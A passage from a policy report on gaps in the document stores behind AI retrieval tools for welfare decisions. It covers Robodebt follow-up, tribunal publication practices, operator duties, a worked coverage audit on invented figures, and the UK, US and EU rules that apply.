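It is unclear whether recommendation 20.1 has been carried out. At about the same time, the Department of Social Services' ministerial release *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* listed 25 of the 26 recommendations assigned to Services Australia as implemented and only work on data-matching as unfinished, which would mean that 20.1 was complete. Two years after the Royal Commission, the welfare body ACOSS was still complaining that the government had not carried out all the recommendations, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*.

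Describing recommendation 15.2 as "implemented" also overstates what the government did. It decided that "clear, concise and succinct summaries" of legal issues would serve ministers better than the advice itself. But officials had removed the word "averaging" from the summary of Robodebt that went to Cabinet. Recommendations 15.3 and 15.4 partly make up for this. A proposal must now make clear what legal advice exists, which risks it covers, who gave it, and whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with it. Ministers can then ask for the advice, provided the official filled in the form honestly.

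The new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024. Under its *Publication of decisions policy* (2024), it publishes every ruling that its president identifies as significant for law or government policy, and nearly all rulings from its appeals panel. Senior members choose other rulings to publish, using criteria such as novelty or whether the rulings reflect "a range of outcomes". Carney's first ruling against income averaging would almost certainly have qualified as significant if somebody had brought it to the president's attention.

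Its predecessor, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, published a random selection of rulings in some migration and child support cases, with targets of generally at least 25% from March 2018, according to its *What decisions does the AAT publish*. A random quarter keeps the ratio of wins to losses roughly right, but any particular ruling has a three in four chance of being left out. Choosing by significance should catch the important rulings, but readers can't work out from them how often the department loses. A tribunal could use both methods and publish its totals as well.

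The law forbids the Administrative Review Tribunal to identify the people in benefit cases, so its staff must redact those rulings before publishing them, which costs money. The tribunal's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) counts 6,682 social security cases finalised in the year. If every case ended in a ruling and each ruling took half an hour to redact, the work would take about 3,340 hours, or two full-time staff. That would cost little compared with Robodebt, but the tribunal had more than 112,000 cases waiting and could not recruit enough people.

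Delays can also keep rulings unpublished. In February 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal (2025) told a freedom of information applicant that 21 of its disability rulings were unpublished, not counting those under a ban, and that a system fault, since fixed, had caused delays. In a related reply, the tribunal had no figure for how many it would eventually publish.

Britain has made a simpler change. The Upper Tribunal's Administrative Appeals Chamber, which hears second-tier benefit appeals, used to publish social security decisions only if the judge thought them of wider interest. Under its *Practice Statement* (2025), it has published all its substantive final decisions since 7 April 2025 on the National Archives' Find Case Law service. It expected the number published to roughly triple. An operator whose tool draws only on GOV.UK should check whether the tool is receiving the additional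 decisions.

### When the tribunal tells the minister

A published ruling may go unread. In *Identifying and notifying systemic issues*, Kyrou (2026) explains that, as president of an Australian tribunal, he must also inform ministers and agencies of systemic issues in its cases. The agency then has three months to tell the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors such decisions, what it is doing about the problem. He also posts the notices online, so a pattern of bad decisions can become public even if the agency never appeals.

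He had given two notices by July 2026. He cannot follow all of the more than 65,000 cases the tribunal finalises each year, so he has asked all members and staff to watch for patterns. The second notice came after a registry worker spotted a pattern of the government automatically taking people's tax refunds to pay alleged family benefit debts.

The other notice arose from *FTXB*, an August 2024 ruling on how to divide income between fortnights. The Department of Social Services disagreed with the tribunal, announced that it would keep using its own interpretation, and appealed. The president asked whether an agency may keep using its own interpretation before a court has decided. The Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position*, published in June 2026, says that an agency cannot ignore an interpretation it disagrees with, but can appeal or ask a court to suspend the ruling.

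In 2026 the High Court upheld the department's interpretation. The department had also acted far better than it had in Robodebt, because it disclosed its disagreement and took the question to a higher court. But adverse records can mislead too. An AI tool that retrieved *FTXB* without the High Court's decision would now give an official the wrong law.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four agencies use tribunal rulings. Services Australia now checks each incoming ruling for wider implications, can search outcomes by keyword, and sends Social Services every ruling that changed a decision. The Ombudsman could not tell from the records whether Services Australia managers' discussions of significant rulings affected everyday decisions.

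None of the four agencies put much effort into learning from cases that settle. Of Services Australia's cases that reach the second appeal, 81% settle. A settlement produces no ruling, so if the agency tends to settle the cases it expects to lose, the remaining rulings will make it look more successful than it is. A rule on publishing rulings cannot fix this, because the agency would have to record why it settled.

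### Duties for whoever runs a document store

The operator's simplest duty is to publish a coverage statement, which lists the kinds of record in the store, the bodies that wrote them, the dates they cover and the relevant kinds that are missing. Canada's Social Security Tribunal does something similar on its website, where it writes "We publish many, but not all, decisions online" and links to statistics. The operator of a benefits tool might state that the tool holds the department's guidance up to 30 November and no tribunal rulings. Writing the statement takes a few hours and requires the operator to admit the gap. The statement becomes useless if the operator uses a vague phrase such as "a wide range of official sources" or forgets to update it.

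An exclusion log records what the operator kept out, who decided, when and why. After Social Services left the Clayton Utz draft unfinished, the Royal Commission recommended a similar record for draft legal advice. Under its recommendation, the department should either finish a draft within three months or record its reasons for leaving it unfinished. Nobody could write a reason for each of the roughly 600,000 GOV.UK pages outside GOV.UK Chat's store, but the team could log each filter rule, the number of pages it removes and a sample of those pages. The log fails if every entry gives the reason "not relevant". It also cannot include a ruling that the operator has never heard of, so an audit is needed as well.

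Stores also need to keep dated versions, because official documents change after publication. The Administrative Review Tribunal can recall a ruling and replace it with an amended one, but a store's copy of the original will not update automatically. If the store keeps every version with its dates, an inspector can later see what a caseworker saw.

In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) built a store of this kind. Only approved, current versions can be searched, and the software records which ones an AI system used. In a test with outdated versions planted among the current ones, the system passed 97% of the time, against 90% to 93% for ordinary keyword search, and used about a third as much text. The test had only 30 questions, so the difference may be only one or two answers. The lead author also works for a company in this market.

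Their other experiment gives a stronger reason to log what a tool retrieves. They ran the same 50 questions repeatedly against 1,060 documents, using a common kind of index that searches by meaning. For 80% of the questions, the index did not return the same documents every time. An inspector with an exact copy of the store may therefore be unable to reconstruct what one official saw. Logging each answer's sources solves this, but the log also contains what officials asked about real people, so the operator has to protect it and decide when to delete it.

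Caveats and later reversals should stay attached to the document they affect. The operator stores a notice such as "not binding", "overturned in 2026" or "the publisher no longer relies on this report" and copies it to every passage when the software splits the document. The interface should print the notice beside the link, because a language model may leave it out of a short answer. This duty is probably the most expensive, since somebody has to follow the later history of every document. It can also introduce bias if staff are quicker to mark adverse rulings as overturned than favourable ones.

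The operator should also search for adverse records whenever staff add a new policy document, because balancing what the tool retrieves cannot supply records missing from its collection. The main risk is a half-hearted search, so someone other than the policy's author should do it and ask claimants' lawyers and advice centres for rulings that the department lost.

Finally, a tool needs a plain message for searches that find nothing, such as "No ruling found. This tool does not hold tribunal rulings, so check the tribunal's website." The software should take the words "This tool does not hold tribunal rulings" from the coverage statement, so that the model does not have to guess what the store lacks.

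Being candid may drive some users away. Cruz Degante found that 53% of people left the Tlaxcala portal when it asked them to clarify a question. The portal could have safely handled 93% of 200 test questions if every user had answered its follow-up questions, but only 71% after he allowed for those who would leave. Caseworkers can also stop using the tool, though less easily than the public. They may also stop reading a warning that appears under every answer, so it should appear only when the question concerns something missing from the store.

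### A coverage audit on invented numbers

A coverage audit tests whether the records missing from a store differ in content from those in it. The auditor starts from a full register of the tribunal's rulings, including unpublished ones.

Suppose the register has 2,000 rulings on a debt policy, 800 favourable to the department and 1,200 adverse. The auditor draws 150 of each at random and looks for all 300 in the store. At ten minutes per ruling, the search takes 50 hours.

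| | Sampled | Found in the store | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Adverse | 150 | 83 | 55% |

The gap is 35 percentage points. A different random sample would give a slightly different result, and the usual 95% margin for the gap is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 150 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 150) ≈ 0.09

So the true gap is probably between 25 and 44 points, far too large to be due to chance. With only 30 rulings of each kind, the margin of error would have been about 21 points, and the auditor would have known that there was a gap but not whether it was moderate or huge.

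If these pass rates hold for the whole register, the store contains about 720 favourable rulings and 660 adverse ones. An official counting them would conclude that the department wins 52% of its cases, when it actually wins 40%.

The auditor then needs to find out why the rulings are missing. For example, the exclusion log might show that a filter on document type removed 38 of the 67 missing adverse rulings and that 20 were waiting for staff to add them, while the other nine do not appear in the log. The filter may have let in most of the favourable rulings only because the department's manual reprints them. The operator can change the filter, clear the backlog and investigate the nine without anyone having to prove that rulings were hidden deliberately.

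A ruling can be in the store and still never reach an official, so the auditor should also test the tool with questions that the stored rulings should answer. If the store holds 90% of favourable rulings and 55% of adverse ones, and the tool retrieves 80% of the favourable rulings it holds and 60% of the adverse ones, then officials see 72% of all favourable rulings but only 33% of adverse ones. A favourable ruling is then more than twice as likely to reach them.

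The audit depends on someone labelling each ruling as favourable or adverse, and many rulings are partly both. Random labelling mistakes will usually make the gap look smaller than it is. An operator who knows the date of the audit can also fill the store beforehand. The audit counts all rulings equally, so the auditor should check every ruling by a higher court separately.

### When no full register exists

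Many tribunals and departments have no usable register. Human Services received every ruling on Robodebt but could not list them when the Royal Commission asked. A department that is a party to every case can at least start one now by recording the case number, outcome and legal question of each new ruling.

If the tribunal numbers its cases in sequence, an auditor may be able to check past cases by drawing numbers at random and asking the tribunal for the outcome of each. Comparing totals is quicker but riskier, because duplicates and procedural orders can hide missing rulings, as McAlister found with the legal databases.

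Another method uses two incomplete lists. Suppose a welfare advice centre knows of 60 adverse rulings and a law clinic knows of 80, and that 24 are on both lists. The centre therefore knows of 24 of the clinic's 80, or 30%. If it knows of about 30% of all adverse rulings, then its 60 rulings suggest a total of about 200:

estimated total = (60 × 80) / 24 = 200

If the store holds 50 adverse rulings, its coverage is about 25%. This calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a ruling more likely to be on the other. Both organisations will probably know the famous rulings, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small, so the store will look more complete than it is. The auditor should treat 25% as optimistic, and repeat the calculation for favourable rulings before concluding that the store is one-sided.

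When there is no second list either, operators should state in the coverage statement that nobody knows how much is missing. They can still ask users and claimants' lawyers to report missing rulings, and publish how many they add as a result. Like Rule 32.1 in the American courts, this works only if someone outside already knows about the ruling.

### Which current rules reach document stores

Most rules and guidance on AI deal with models, training data and security. Even work that covers retrieval often deals with other issues. For example, the headings on retrieval in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) cover access to documents, tampered collections, deletion, and telling search failures from writing failures.

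In Britain, central government departments must publish a transparency record for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The GOV.UK Chat team entered "N/A" in the form's field on whether data are complete and representative. Adding a question about what the document store leaves out would fix this. The government's AI Playbook of February 2025 sets ten principles for civil servants, such as knowing the limits of AI and keeping meaningful human control, but none is specifically about the documents that a tool can search.

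Under White House budget office guidance in place since April 2025, American federal agencies must assess the effects of "high-impact" AI before using it, along with the quality of the relevant data, which could include a document store. But AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a significant decision, and an agency might argue that a search tool never meets this test because a caseworker makes the decision. The guidance also does not bind the state agencies that run SNAP. A separate executive order from July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, but a neutral model can still write one-sided answers if the documents in its store favor one side.

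The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule on document stores. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they help authorities examine asylum applications or help judges research and interpret facts and the law. It makes an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence a decision, so some search tools may be exempt.

The Act's best-known data rules, in Article 10, apply to the data that developers use to train and test models. Article 26 includes a rule on input data, which the Act defines as data that a system receives or directly acquires and uses to produce its output. An authority that controls a high-risk system's input data must ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Documents that a tool retrieves appear to fit the definition of input data, and a store that holds 90% of favourable rulings but 55%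 of adverse ones would be hard to call representative. The Act does not explain how to measure representativeness, but a coverage audit would be one way.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 delayed them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for asylum and court tools. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already in use before the start date. The Act's public register will also be of little help to asylum seekers, because entries for asylum tools go into a section that the public cannot see. The Act does not apply to the Home Office, which is a British department.
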